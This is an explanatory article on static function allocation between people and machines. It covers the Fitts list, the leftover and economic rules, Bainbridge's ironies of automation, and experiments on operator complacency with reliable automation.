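# Static function allocation between humans and machines: comparison, leftover and economic allocation and their weaknesses

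## What is function allocation, and what makes it static?

Function allocation is the design decision about which functions of a system people perform and which ones machines perform. It is part of human factors engineering, the discipline that fits equipment and work to people. The decision arises wherever people and automation operate something together, such as an aircraft, a power station, an assembly line or a car. Three rules dominate the older literature. Designers can give each function to the better performer, automate every function that a machine can take over, or choose whichever performer costs less. All three rules are static because they fix the allocation once, before the system goes into service.

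### Functions, operators and automation

A function is something a system must do to reach its goals. *Automation*, a chapter in a human factors guide for aircraft maintenance, adds that a function specifies what must happen but not how. A function must also leave open whether a human or a machine performs it, because that is what function allocation decides.

Nectar's *User-Centred Requirements Handbook*, a guide for designers of computer systems, illustrates function allocation with a bank machine that reports an error. The functions are finding the cause, refilling the cash or receipt paper if either has run out, and calling an engineer if a part has failed. The handbook outlines two ways to divide these functions between the machine and the bank's staff. In the first, the machine finds the cause, calls the engineer automatically if the fault is mechanical, and shows a signal when it needs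 cash or paper, so the staff only refill it. In the second, the machine displays only a warning, and a member of staff finds the cause, then refills the machine or phones the engineer. The automatic call is faster, but the staff can't look into the problem first and may feel that the engineer controls them. The manual design leaves them in charge of the process, but they may not notice the warning for a while, leaving customers to find the machine out of order.

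The operator is the person who runs or supervises the system. Automation is what the machine does in the operator's place, though definitions differ slightly. Krinner (2008), in the German psychology dissertation *Design von Assistenz*, gives two. Wickens and colleagues define automation as a machine taking on a task the operator would otherwise perform. Parasuraman and Riley define it as a machine carrying out a function that a human used to carry out, and they point out that what counts as automation will therefore change with time. Krinner adopts their definition. By that definition a bank machine is automation, because tellers used to hand out cash, though few customers would now call it that.

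Automation does not have to take over a whole function. The maintenance guide's definition also covers parts of tasks, and the guide allows designers to assign a function to a person, a machine or a combination of the two. Each of the three classical rules instead assigns the entire function to either a person or a machine.

### Where the decision falls in a design

Designers allocate functions early in the design process. *Appropriate Automation Integrating Technical, Human, Organizational, Economic and Cultural Factors* (Martin, Kivinen and colleagues, 1991) reproduces a scheme from a European research project on a flexible assembly cell. Designers specify the requirements, then specify the functions and allocate them, and only then specify the subsystems and design the hardware and software. On the human side, allocation comes before organizational structure and job design. The order matters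 because the later steps depend on the allocation. An engineer who designs the bank machine's fault sensors needs to know whether the machine or the staff will diagnose faults, and so does the manager who writes the staff's job descriptions.

Martin and colleagues concede that design in practice runs in cycles, and GEIA's *Human Engineering*, an industry guideline, describes allocation as a process that designers repeat. According to the Nectar handbook, designers often allocate functions without noticing, although the choice shapes every job the users will have. Krinner reports a stronger objection from Fuld, who argued in 2000 that engineers hardly ever allocate functions from first principles, but start from concepts, prototypes or earlier versions of the system and then pick the best one or combine several. If Fuld is right, designers inherit much of the allocation from the designs they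 start with. Either way, they make the allocation before anyone operates the finished system.

### The three rules and their names

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes the rules in much this form:

- Comparison allocation gives each function to whichever of person and machine performs it better. Its best-known tool is the Fitts list of 1951, a list of what each side does better.
- Leftover allocation automates every function that can be automated and gives people the rest.
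- Economic allocation gives each function to whichever of person and machine costs less. Even where the technology exists, a person gets the function if automating it would cost more than hiring someone.

Robert Bailey's 1982 textbook on human performance engineering introduced the names "comparison" and "leftover" for allocation strategies. In 1991 William Rouse, an American systems engineer, grouped comparison, leftover and economic allocation as the three traditional types. Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, repeated Rouse's grouping in his 2003 chapter and in two later Japanese texts.

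Whether Bailey also coined "economic allocation" is less certain. The term appears in a list of six strategies that goes back to the 1989 edition of his book, to Volpert and to Grote and colleagues, and the list does not show which source contributed which strategy. The other three strategies show what the traditional types leave out. Under the humanized task approach, designers treat the operator as a resource and automate in ways that use human strengths. Flexible allocation treats person and machine as partners and lets functions move between them. The maintenance guide uses the same term for functions that either can perform, where someone chooses at the moment of use and can reverse the choice, as with a car's speed control. Redundant automation keeps the person or the machine as a safety backup.

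Rouse's label for the three types, "traditional", was partly a criticism. In *The Human Role in Advanced Manufacturing Systems* (1988), he had already written that lists of human and computer abilities, popular in aerospace in the 1950s and 1960s, were at best a first step in allocation. His doubts went back to a US Air Force project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit, begun at the University of Illinois in 1974. Inagaki recounts that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. Sorting functions by who was better at them did not help much, because often either could do the job acceptably. Rouse later recalled that this frustration made the team ask why a function should belong to only one performer. That question led to the distinction between static and dynamic allocation.

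### Who does what, but not when

In a static allocation, designers assign each function to a human or a machine at design time, and the assignment stays the same throughout operation. All three rules produce static allocations because, as Inagaki explains, they settle "who does what" but not "when". With the comparison rule, designers ask whether a human or a machine performs the function better. With the leftover rule, they ask whether a machine can perform it, and with the economic rule, they compare the costs of the two. They treat each answer as true for the whole life of the system. A later redesign may use new facts and produce a different allocation, but that allocation is also static.

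Formally, a static allocation is a mapping A(f) that assigns each function f to either the person or the machine. Dynamic allocation adds time and becomes A(f, t), so a function can switch between the person and the machine. With n functions there are 2ⁿ possible static allocations, a limited choice when n is small and conditions vary.

Inagaki's aircraft example has two functions (n = 2). Lateral navigation keeps the aircraft on its horizontal path, and vertical navigation manages its climb, level flight and descent. On a typical flight, the two functions pass between human and machine several times.

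| Phase of flight | Lateral navigation | Vertical navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Pilots | Pilots |
| Climb | Pilots | Automation |
| Cruise | Automation | Automation |
| Descent and landing | Pilots may take this back | Or they may take this back |

If the designers had to choose one allocation for the entire flight, they would have four options. The pilots could handle both functions, in which case the aircraft would need no navigation automation. The automation could handle lateral navigation and the pilots vertical navigation, or the other way round. Or the automation could handle both. Inagaki considers it obvious that none of the four is practical. If the allocation could change between phases, four phases with four possible allocations each would give 4⁴ = 256 schedules. Only four of these keep the same allocation throughout, and the schedule that pilots usually fly is not one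 of them.

The example is only an illustration, and its four options are not equally bad. Flying by hand through hours of cruise is plainly a poor use of a crew. Full automation is harder to dismiss, since the maintenance guide describes modern aircraft as able to take off, correct their course en route and land automatically. Its weakness is that it would have to work "in all circumstances". Under a static allocation nobody takes over from the machine, so it has to handle every situation in which its function arises, including the rare ones.

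Inagaki also describes a rare case. A crew flying north toward an airport has programmed the computer for an automatic landing on Runway 01. The controller tells them that a very strong south wind forces them to use Runway 19 instead. They must fly past the airport and come back from the north, over mountains, which will delay their landing by at least ten minutes. Runway 19 has no equipment for automatic landings, so the pilots disengage the autopilot and fly the approach by hand, under time pressure. If the designers had permanently assigned control of the flight path to the automation, the crew could not have landed on Runway 19.

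The classical rules take no account of time, but they can still make control pass between human and machine by flight phase if the functions in the example are divided more finely. Designers could split lateral navigation into "lateral navigation during climb" and "lateral navigation during cruise", then apply any of the three rules to each part. This works for the ordinary flight but less well for Runway 19, because designers can only split a function along conditions they have foreseen. Splitting also creates an extra function, the handover, which somebody has to perform.

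### Static, dynamic and adaptive

Dynamic allocation is any arrangement in which functions can pass between person and machine during operation. In *Function Allocation between Humans and Machines*, Inagaki (2004) gives the example of a driver who sees a car about to cut in, switches off the adaptive cruise control to avoid its abrupt reaction, adjusts the gap by hand and switches the system on again. Adaptive allocation is a type of dynamic allocation in which stated criteria determine when a function moves. The criteria may concern the surroundings, the operator's performance or the operator's workload, which is how much attention and effort the operator's functions require at a given time.

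The landing on Runway 19 was dynamic but not adaptive, because no criterion about performance or workload triggered the reallocation, which made the pilots' work harder. Inagaki thinks building in dynamic allocation without such criteria would be almost useless, and he notes that researchers use "dynamic" and "adaptive" almost interchangeably. His runway case seems slightly at odds with this view, because the crew needed a handover that did not depend on such criteria. *Adaptive task sharing between humans and cobots* (Schmidbauer, 2022), a thesis on robots that work alongside people in assembly, also distinguishes adaptive systems, which adjust themselves, from adaptable ones, which the user adjusts.

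Designers can combine static and dynamic allocation, which *A Generalized Framework for Human-Machine Function Allocation* treats as two phases of one method. In the first phase, designers set out the possible allocations based on the strengths and weaknesses of people and machines and the demands of the task. In the second, they use situational factors to keep the allocation flexible.

### The charges against the rules

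Inagaki (2018), in *機能配分* ("Function allocation"), objects that comparison allocation evaluates functions one at a time, although an operator may have to perform several at once. He also faults leftover and economic allocation for ignoring the people who will do the work, who can end up with troublesome or monotonous tasks, or unsure which tasks are theirs. Schmidbauer lists harms that researchers attribute to static allocation, including lost skills, complacency, difficulty in taking back control, and weaker situation awareness, which is the operator's grasp of what the system is doing and will do next. Some of these could occur in any heavily automated system, so how much the fixed allocation contributes to them still has to be tested.

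Jordan made a more basic criticism in 1963. He argued that people and machines are not comparable and that designers should make them support each other, a view known as complementarity. Martin and colleagues, including Rouse, took the same position in 1991. If they are right, the mistake is treating the operator as one more performer with a cost and a speed, and letting functions move between people and machines during operation would not by itself correct it.

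## How does comparison allocation decide who does what?

Designers who use comparison allocation list the functions of the system, estimate how well a person and a machine would perform each one, and assign each function to whichever would do better. The estimates take a lot of data, so designers have usually relied on a general list of human and machine abilities instead. The best-known list comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control, which included more cautions about the list than many later users noticed.

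### The rule as an inequality

Let P_H(f) be the expected performance of a person on function f, and P_M(f) the expected performance of a machine. Both use the same scale, on which higher is better. The rule is then:

- A(f) = person, if P_H(f) > P_M(f)
- A(f) = machine, if P_M(f) > P_H(f)

If the two estimates are equal, the rule gives no answer. Otherwise only their order matters, so a machine gets the function whether it is slightly better than a person or ten times better.

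To make the two estimates, designers need a measure that applies to both the person and the machine. Speed and accuracy are common choices, but a machine may be faster and a person more accurate, so designers have to decide how much accuracy they would give up for a given gain in speed. They also need to specify which operators they are assessing, since operators differ in ability and training. If the machine does not exist yet, designers have to predict its performance.

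Which performer is better can also depend on conditions. In an invented example, a controller notices 95% of developing conflicts between aircraft in light traffic but only 80% in heavy traffic, while a machine notices 90% in both. Their averages are equal when a third of conflicts develop in heavy traffic. At an airport where a quarter do, the controller averages 91.25% and gets the function. At an airport where half do, the controller averages 87.5% and the machine gets the function, although neither performer's abilities differ between the airports. Designers who care more about the worst case than the average would choose the machine at both airports.

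Without such figures, designers can ask which abilities a function requires and look up, usually in the Fitts list, whether people or machines are better at them. A machine would get the function of sounding an alarm whenever two aircraft come too close, because that takes fast, routine responses. Handling an unprecedented emergency would go to a person because it takes judgment.

### The 1951 report

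The list first appeared in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, edited the report and wrote it with nine other psychologists. The group declined to say who wrote which chapter, so nobody can confidently credit the list to Fitts alone.

The Air Navigation Development Board, a US government body planning new equipment for air traffic control, paid for the work. The psychologists were to plan a long-range research program on the people who would use that equipment. They visited control centers, surveyed sixty controllers and drafted the report in August 1950. More than 25 other specialists then commented on the drafts. The list is a short summary near the end of a seven-page chapter on basic design questions.

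To plan the research, Fitts and colleagues considered four possibilities for what people would do in a future control system. Control could be fully automatic, automatic with people monitoring it, or largely automatic with people performing certain critical functions. Or people could keep primary control and work with better displays, computers and communications. The group did not settle on one, though they argued against relying on human monitors.

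They observed that anyone who decides to develop a machine for an operation has usually already decided that the machine can do it better, faster or more reliably than a person, which is an informal version of comparison allocation. They added that there were few rules for making this decision, and they offered their list as a start.

### The eleven statements

Fitts and colleagues concluded that people appeared to surpass the machines of the day in six abilities and that machines appeared to surpass people in five.

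| Better performer in 1951 | Ability | Reason or example given |
|---|---|---|
| People | Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | On a dark night, the eye can pick out a match flaring 15 miles away |
| People | Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Drivers recognize their own car from any angle, in any light, clean or dusty |
| People | Improvising and using flexible procedures | A machine tries only the solutions its designer planned |
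| People | Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Machine memories were inefficient at the selective recall that unusual problems require |
| People | Reasoning inductively, from many observations to a general principle | Nobody had managed to build a machine that could |
| People | Exercising judgment | An experienced controller can draw on similar emergencies to handle a new one |
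| Machines | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely | People need more than a tenth of a second to start moving a control, even in ideal conditions |
| Machines | Performing repetitive, routine tasks | Machines make fewer errors, respond more uniformly and do not get bored |
| Machines | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely | People find it hard to clear their memory for the next task |
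| Machines | Reasoning deductively, including calculation | A computer can work through every deduction from a set of rules, though people must supply the rules |
| Machines | Doing many different things at once | A person can work effectively on only one demanding problem at a time |

The source report describes the evidence for these statements as fairly complete on some points and little better than informed opinion on others. Reaction time was one of the measured abilities. In a 1947 flight experiment by Milton and colleagues, pilots sat blindfolded until they were disoriented, then looked at their instruments and tried to level the aircraft. They took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls, compared with 1.35 seconds when they could see the ground instead. The report calls judgment a nebulous ability and gives no measurements of it, only the example of the experienced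 controller. The list gives both abilities the same kind of one-line statement, so a designer who reads only the list cannot tell which is better supported.

The list also varies within the report. The summary at the front splits speed and power into two machine abilities, making six on each side, and lists "memory" but not judgment among the human abilities. The chapter itself explains judgment as largely a matter of storing experience and recalling the right part of it, so the authors may have seen little difference between the two. But a designer allocating a function that requires judgment would find judgment listed in only one version.

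### The cautions that came with the list

When Fitts and colleagues introduced the human half of the list, they warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do in future. They compared humans only with "present-day machines", so the list never claimed that human strengths were permanent, whether or not its statements still hold.

Their longest caution is about monitoring. Citing experiments by Mackworth from 1949 and 1950, they wrote that people become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep, in tasks with long periods of inactivity. Controllers must also follow the situation all along, not just stay awake, because taking over in an emergency requires understanding the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it. They concluded that operators need active and interesting work, and that monitoring is one of the worst jobs for keeping a person alert.

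They therefore proposed that machines should monitor people. Equipment could, for example, prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railroads already worked this way, with people keeping the trains moving while automatic equipment guarded against collisions. They conceded that people did monitor electrical substations and might be the more dependable monitors in some special cases. They treated their view as a hypothesis and suggested testing it in power plants and at military lookout posts, where people already worked as monitors. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, expected some readers to disagree with it.

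The list favors machines for routine work, but somebody usually has to watch a machine that does this work. Monitoring is not among the eleven statements, so the list does not help a designer decide who should do it, and a designer who uses only the list could easily miss the problem.

The third caution is that operators may lose skills they stop practicing. Pilots who rely on the autopilot may lose some of their skill at flying by hand, and those who routinely land automatically may get worse at manual landings. Fitts and colleagues named this loss as a criterion for judging equipment but did not study it. The loss complicates the inequality because P_H(f) depends partly on the allocation. If a machine gets the function, the operators' performance on it declines, and a later comparison will favor the machine more strongly than the first one did.

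The authors were less certain about how humans and machines compare under overload. They had heard that automatic telephone exchanges broke down completely in disasters, when human switchboard operators could have put at least some calls through. They doubted that this was a general law, since some people also break down under stress. But they recommended testing systems under increasing load until they fail, because a comparison made only under normal loads would favor a system that does slightly better in light traffic but collapses in heavy traffic over one that keeps working at a reduced level.

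### Longer lists and numerical scores

Later researchers kept the basic idea of these lists, nicknamed MABA-MABA in 1970, and tried to make it more precise. Some wrote longer lists, including Edwards and Lees in 1974 and Swain in 1980. These let designers match a function to an ability more closely, but each entry still shows only whether humans or machines are better, not by how much.

Other methods are quantitative. Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983), in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*, plotted human performance against machine performance in a "decision space" and included a chapter on scoring the "goodness of allocation". A more recent method, for a person and a robot assembling a device, uses an algorithm to weight each task by its estimated difficulty and bases the initial division of work on those weights.

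Quantitative methods have not displaced qualitative ones, however. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, examined 123 sources on function allocation published after 1983. About 39% used qualitative methods, 24% quantitative methods and 27% a mixture, and the review found no statistically meaningful shift toward quantitative methods over time. It left out research on driving, so the shares may differ there. One reason for the slow uptake may be that, as Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist who studied automation, noted in 2000, a model that is made quantitative may apply to fewer situations. The Fitts list, by contrast, has so little detail that designers can use it for almost any system.

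### Reasoning and uncertainty

*Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) replaces the list of abilities with a scale of reasoning. Cummings had spent more than a decade teaching engineers to consider the operator early in a design. She observed that engineers want clear, preferably quantitative criteria, and that lists like the 1951 one attract them because such lists seem to justify replacing an unpredictable person with a predictable machine. The table she prints as "Fitts' list" has eight attributes and different wording from the original, so designers who say they use the Fitts list may not all be using the same one.

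Cummings's scale starts from skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behavior, which the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished in 1983. She added expertise as a fourth kind. She also added uncertainty, which is high when information is missing or unreliable and many factors are unknown. Uncertainty tends to rise from skills toward expertise, and so does the strength of people relative to machines.

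| Behavior | What it involves | Example from flying | Role for automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | Practiced movements, corrected by constant feedback | Holding heading, altitude and airspeed | Best candidate, if the sensors are reliable |
| Rule-based | Choosing and following a procedure | Looking up what to do when an engine light comes on | Possible candidate, if the rules are well established and tested |
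| Knowledge-based | Making a plan from an understanding of the situation | Deciding whether to land on a river after losing both engines | Organizing, filtering and combining data for a person |
| Expertise | Using knowledge under very different conditions | Drawing on experience of many system failures | Helping a person, as a teammate |

In 2009 the captain of US Airways Flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines and chose to land on the Hudson River rather than at a nearby airport. Meanwhile, the aircraft's flight control system trimmed the plane, computed the best gliding speed and adjusted the pitch, which pilots find hard to maintain by hand. Cummings classifies the captain's decision as knowledge-based and holding speed and pitch as skill-based. A designer who treated "land the aircraft after engine failure" as one function and gave all of it to the better performer would have lost either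 the captain's decision or the computer's precision.

Uncertainty can also change whether a human or a machine should do a task, even when the kind of behavior stays the same. Cummings considers most of driving skill-based, and cars could park themselves in 2014. Following a traffic officer's gestures was much harder for a driverless car, because computer vision was unreliable in uncertain scenes. Driverless mining trucks, by contrast, drive so predictably that programmers have to add some variation to keep them from following exactly the same tracks and wearing ruts into the road. By her account, designers should ask whether the sensors provide reliable enough data before they ask who has the better skills.

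A person may not be the better choice when uncertainty is high. Before Air France 447 crashed in 2009, ice caused its speed sensors to give the crew false information. Cummings attributes the crash to the pilots' lack of knowledge or expertise to cope. She considers a pilot who has flown thousands of hours without a failure less of an expert than one who has handled many failures in the same time. Designers who assign difficult, uncertain functions to people therefore assume that those people will get the necessary experience.

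Cummings supports her scale mainly with examples and her experience of what helps students understand the problem. She does not test whether designers who use it produce better systems, and she calls function allocation as much art as science. Her judgment that computers could not yet reason from knowledge applied to 2014, and Dickerson and colleagues write that machines now match or exceed people at some tasks that once seemed uniquely human. Designers can still use the scale after such changes, because they can move the boundary between person and machine and keep the distinction between kinds of reasoning.

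It does depart from strict comparison allocation in one respect, because Cummings often recommends that person and machine share rule-based and knowledge-based functions. She cites an experiment in which one operator directed several robots in a search task. When the operator could coach the highly automated system, results were up to 50% better than when the automation worked alone. She does not report how well the operator would have done without automation. But the inequality omits the shared option, since designers compare only P_H(f) with P_M(f) and never estimate how well person and machine would do together.

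### Objections to the rule as a method

Inagaki reports that Price in 1985 and Sharit in 1997 criticized the Fitts list as too general and not quantitative. Price had helped write the 1983 nuclear method, so he had tried to supply the missing numbers himself. The first statement on the list, that people are better at detecting small amounts of light, shows how generality can mislead. Radar detects approaching aircraft by radio waves, which people cannot sense, but someone relying on the statement might assign the task to a person. Fitts and colleagues mention in their chapter that machines can respond to wavelengths beyond human eyes and ears, but they leave this out of the one-line statement.

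Many functions also require several of the listed abilities. Planning the order aircraft land in takes calculation, which machines do better, and may take judgment, which humans do better, if an aircraft is in trouble. The list has no weights, so it supports giving the function to either the human or the machine. Designers can split the function into smaller ones until each requires a single ability, but they have to decide where to split it and who will coordinate the parts.

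Thomas Sheridan, an American engineer who studied how people supervise automation, raised a more serious difficulty in 2002. He argued that designers need context-dependent data to use the list, and that most of these data are unavailable. In the example of the controller and the machine, knowing that people are generally good at noticing patterns would not settle the allocation. Designers would need the controller's and the machine's detection rates in light and in heavy traffic, and the share of conflicts that develop under each condition. They might also need to know how the controller's rate changes over a shift, since Inagaki notes that operators may lose their advantage when they are tired or short of time.

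Collecting data of this kind was already the first objective of the 1951 research program, which set out to find how well people can be expected to perform particular control tasks, how much individuals vary, and how to measure people and machines in terms that allow a meaningful comparison. More than seventy years later, Dickerson and colleagues still describe a need for human performance data to set initial allocations. They see simplified simulators of nuclear control rooms as a partial solution, because researchers can use them to test different allocations cheaply on large numbers of people who are not trained operators. These simulators concentrate on skill-based and rule-based tasks, which novices and operators perform in much the same way. They will provide much less data on functions that require expert judgment, for which designers have the most trouble estimating either side of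 the inequality.

Even complete data would leave some allocations undecided. Critics including Price, and Clegg and colleagues in 1989, pointed out that a person and a machine may both perform a function well, or both perform it badly. If both are good enough, a tiny difference in performance is a poor reason for choosing one, and designers would do better to consider cost, the operator's workload or the quality of the job. Rouse's cockpit team often ran into this case. If neither is good enough, the rule still selects the less bad performer. This may happen with watching a complex automatic system for unforeseen failures, since people lose attention and a machine checks only for the failures its designers thought of. A designer could add a minimum standard to the inequality, but would then need another rule for functions where both performers meet the standard or both fail it.

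Defenders of the list reply that Fitts and colleagues never meant it as a procedure, and the 1951 text supports them. Fitts and colleagues described their statements as a starting point, said that much more specific information was necessary before anyone could determine the best division of labor, and explained that they had tried not to be unduly specific. They recommended consulting experts for actual decisions about what people and machines should do. Sheridan also complained in 2000 that many human factors engineers had treated the list as a kind of gospel. The reply defends Fitts and colleagues well, but a designer who has to allocate a particular function still has to find the numbers, since a general guide can only suggest which comparisons to make. Sheridan, like Jordan, thought that ranking people against machines was itself a mistake, so he proposed keeping the facts about what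 each does best and dropping the ranking.

In 1962 Fitts himself criticized the list. He wrote that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make such a list, and he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". An argument he made two pages earlier may explain why. He argued that if psychologists fully understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could presumably use the model to build a device that performs the function at least as well. So if no such device exists, it is because psychologists do not yet understand the function. On that view, the human half of the list consisted of functions that psychologists could not yet explain in 1951.

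## How does leftover allocation decide, and what work does it leave to people?

Designers who use leftover allocation don't have to search for data on human performance, because they ask only whether a machine can perform each function. They often follow this rule without having chosen it. People are left with monitoring, rare emergencies and some awkward, largely unrelated tasks.

### One question for each function

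The rule has a single condition:

- A(f) = machine, if a machine can perform f to the required standard
- A(f) = person, if it cannot

The leftover rule does not include P_H(f), so how well a person would perform the function does not affect the allocation. In the earlier invented example, the machine notices 90% of developing conflicts between aircraft, whatever the traffic. If the required standard is 90%, the machine gets the function at every airport, including quiet ones where the controller would do better. Raising the standard to 92% gives the function to the controller at every airport, even busy ones where the machine would do better.

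The allocation therefore depends on what designers mean by "can". In *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation*, a review in the Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making, Feigh and Pritchett (2014) argue that designers commonly hold machines to a lower standard than human team members because they consider only the expected conditions. Many autopilots are not rated to fly an aircraft in an unusual attitude or with ice on vital sensors, yet designers would still say that a machine can fly the aircraft. The whole function is then allocated to the machine, although the crew must still fly the aircraft in those conditions.

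Feigh and Pritchett also require that each human or machine be able to perform its assigned functions, both individually and together. Designers who use the leftover rule test only the machine, one function at a time, and don't check whether a person can do what remains.

### How designers drift into the rule

Few designers would defend leftover allocation if it were stated outright, but Feigh and Pritchett think designers apply it implicitly, because they concentrate on what the automation can do and forget to ask what people will then have to do. The field's vocabulary encourages this. If automation means a machine doing what a person used to do, progress means automating more functions. The usual scales of automation also define each level by what the machine does.

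Engineering practice probably adds to the drift. A team can specify, test and buy an automatic function, but the operator's share may not appear in any specification. If Fuld is right that designers usually start from an earlier version of the system, each new version can automate a few more functions without anyone reviewing the shrinking set left to people.

### What remains

People often get the troublesome tasks, which Inagaki compares to what is left of a meal after the machine has eaten the tasty parts. People also get the new function of watching the machine, or watching for conditions in which it will stop working properly.

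The functions left to people need not form a coherent job. Feigh and Pritchett call a set of functions coherent if they draw on the same information and serve a goal the person can recognize. An operator with a coherent set can gather information once and use it for several functions, but an incoherent set requires separate information for each, so a single extra task can add far more work than its size suggests. Automating one task may also save almost no work if the operator still needs the same information for another.

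The functions left to people may also depend closely on the automated ones. Feigh and Pritchett describe a pilot who controls the aircraft's pitch by hand while an automatic throttle controls the engines. Pitch and speed affect each other, so whenever the throttle changes the speed, the pilot has to correct the pitch. A designer who considers each function separately could easily miss this connection.

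### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote the best-known criticism of this approach in *Ironies of Automation* (Automatica, 1983). She discussed industrial plants in which automation runs the process and operators take over when something goes wrong. By "irony" she meant a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of the expected result.

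Her first two ironies concern designers who regard operators as unreliable and want to eliminate them. The first is that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. She had no figures for this because people who had collected them were reluctant to publish numbers that are hard to interpret. The second is that these designers still rely on the operator for every task they cannot think how to automate. The operator can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for them.

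Leftover allocation leaves people the task of taking over by hand. When they do, the process is probably already behaving abnormally, so the operator should be more skilled than average and have less to do than average. Automation makes both less likely, because operators lose skill without practice and then have the extra work of correcting their own clumsy control actions. They may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their last correction.

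The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they made predictions and decisions they could use later, which are more useful than remembered raw readings. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has had no such time and must act on minimal information.

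Bainbridge considered basic monitoring impossible for people. Like Fitts and colleagues, she relied on Mackworth's experiments, and she concluded that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. An automatic alarm can replace them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Having operators write a log does not guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

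She called the next irony more serious. Engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. The computer works faster and weighs more variables, so the operator cannot follow it in real time and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see why it would be good enough to overrule them. Designers could make the computer work at a speed and by methods the operator can follow, but they may lose some of the efficiency they wanted.

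Automatic control can also hide a failure by compensating for it. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) describes a Boeing 747 that lost its rightmost engine in 1985 while flying on autopilot at 41,000 feet. The autopilot lowered the left wing to counteract the aircraft's pull to one side, while the pilots concentrated on their falling airspeed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived, and he regained control only at 9,500 feet. Because compensation can hide failures, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, even though people's ability to keep working at a reduced level is often considered an advantage.

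Operators may resist the job that automation leaves them. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She described monitoring as a very boring job that carries great responsibility but gives operators no chance to acquire or keep the abilities it requires.

Her last point concerns training. Written procedures cannot cover every fault, so designers train operators to follow instructions but also expect them to use their intelligence to fill the gaps. In a plant with frequent alarms, operators at least get practice in the course of their work. But the most successful automated systems rarely need anyone to intervene, so they may need the greatest investment in training.

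Most of this is argument supported by other people's studies, and Bainbridge ran no experiment of her own. She recognized that the difficulties vary with the process. If a plant can safely be left alone for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening before shutting it down. Her claims about monitoring were specific enough to test, and experimenters tested them in the following decade.

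### Less work on average, more at the worst moment

Automation generally reduces the average workload. Feigh and Pritchett note that it helped airlines cut flight crews from three or more people to two. But it can add work in short bursts. When an air traffic controller gives a crew a new route, the pilots have to acknowledge the instruction and may have to find the right charts. In a highly automated aircraft, they also have to do a good deal of reprogramming before it will fly the route.

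The effect on the crew's average workload, measured as the share of their capacity in use, can be misleading. In a hypothetical hour of flight, the controller changes the route once, and the crew spends three minutes dealing with the change.

| | Other 57 minutes | Three minutes after the new clearance | Average for the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying by hand | 50% | 80% | 51.5% |
| Flying on autopilot | 10% | 120% | 15.5% |

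Automation has cut the crew's average workload by more than two-thirds. But for three minutes the crew has more to do than it can manage, which never happens when the pilots fly by hand. An airline that chose its crew size from the average would have too few people for those three minutes. Feigh and Pritchett make the same point about fire stations, which need enough staff for emergencies even though most of them may be idle on an ordinary day.

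The leftover rule tends to give people long quiet periods interrupted by peaks in workload. Steady, predictable work is usually the easiest to automate, so people are left with unusual events, which are harder to automate and often bring several tasks at once. The quiet periods do not make up for the peaks, because people who have lost track of the situation have to catch up just when the workload jumps.

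Bainbridge also cites contrary evidence from a 1981 study by Ephrath and Young, which found that people controlled a single variable better by hand but that an autopilot improved overall control in a complex cockpit simulator. In another 1981 study, by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions but more deeply when the aircraft had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. So an autopilot can reduce a peak in workload as well as cause one, depending on whether it can keep flying through the event without new instructions.

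### How well people watch a reliable machine

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiments to measure how complacency affects performance, ten years after Bainbridge's paper. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while a program looked for system malfunctions and sometimes missed one. For some people the program's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, and for others it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people working with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the program had missed.

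*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on an experiment of this design with 24 adults. In every ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions occurred on four moving meters. At high reliability the program caught 14 of them (87.5%) and left two for the person. At low reliability it caught nine (56.25%) and left seven. After the fourth block, people whose program varied in reliability were noticing more than 80% of its misses, while detection stayed low in the group whose program was constant. Whether the constant reliability was high or low made no significant difference. The experimenters switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant group improved but did not catch up with the varied group.

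The experimenters told people to focus on the two manual tasks, which may explain part of the low detection. But both groups received the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the gap between the groups. The gap more likely arose because people stopped checking a program that always behaved the same way. This is a problem for designers, who usually want automation to be consistent.

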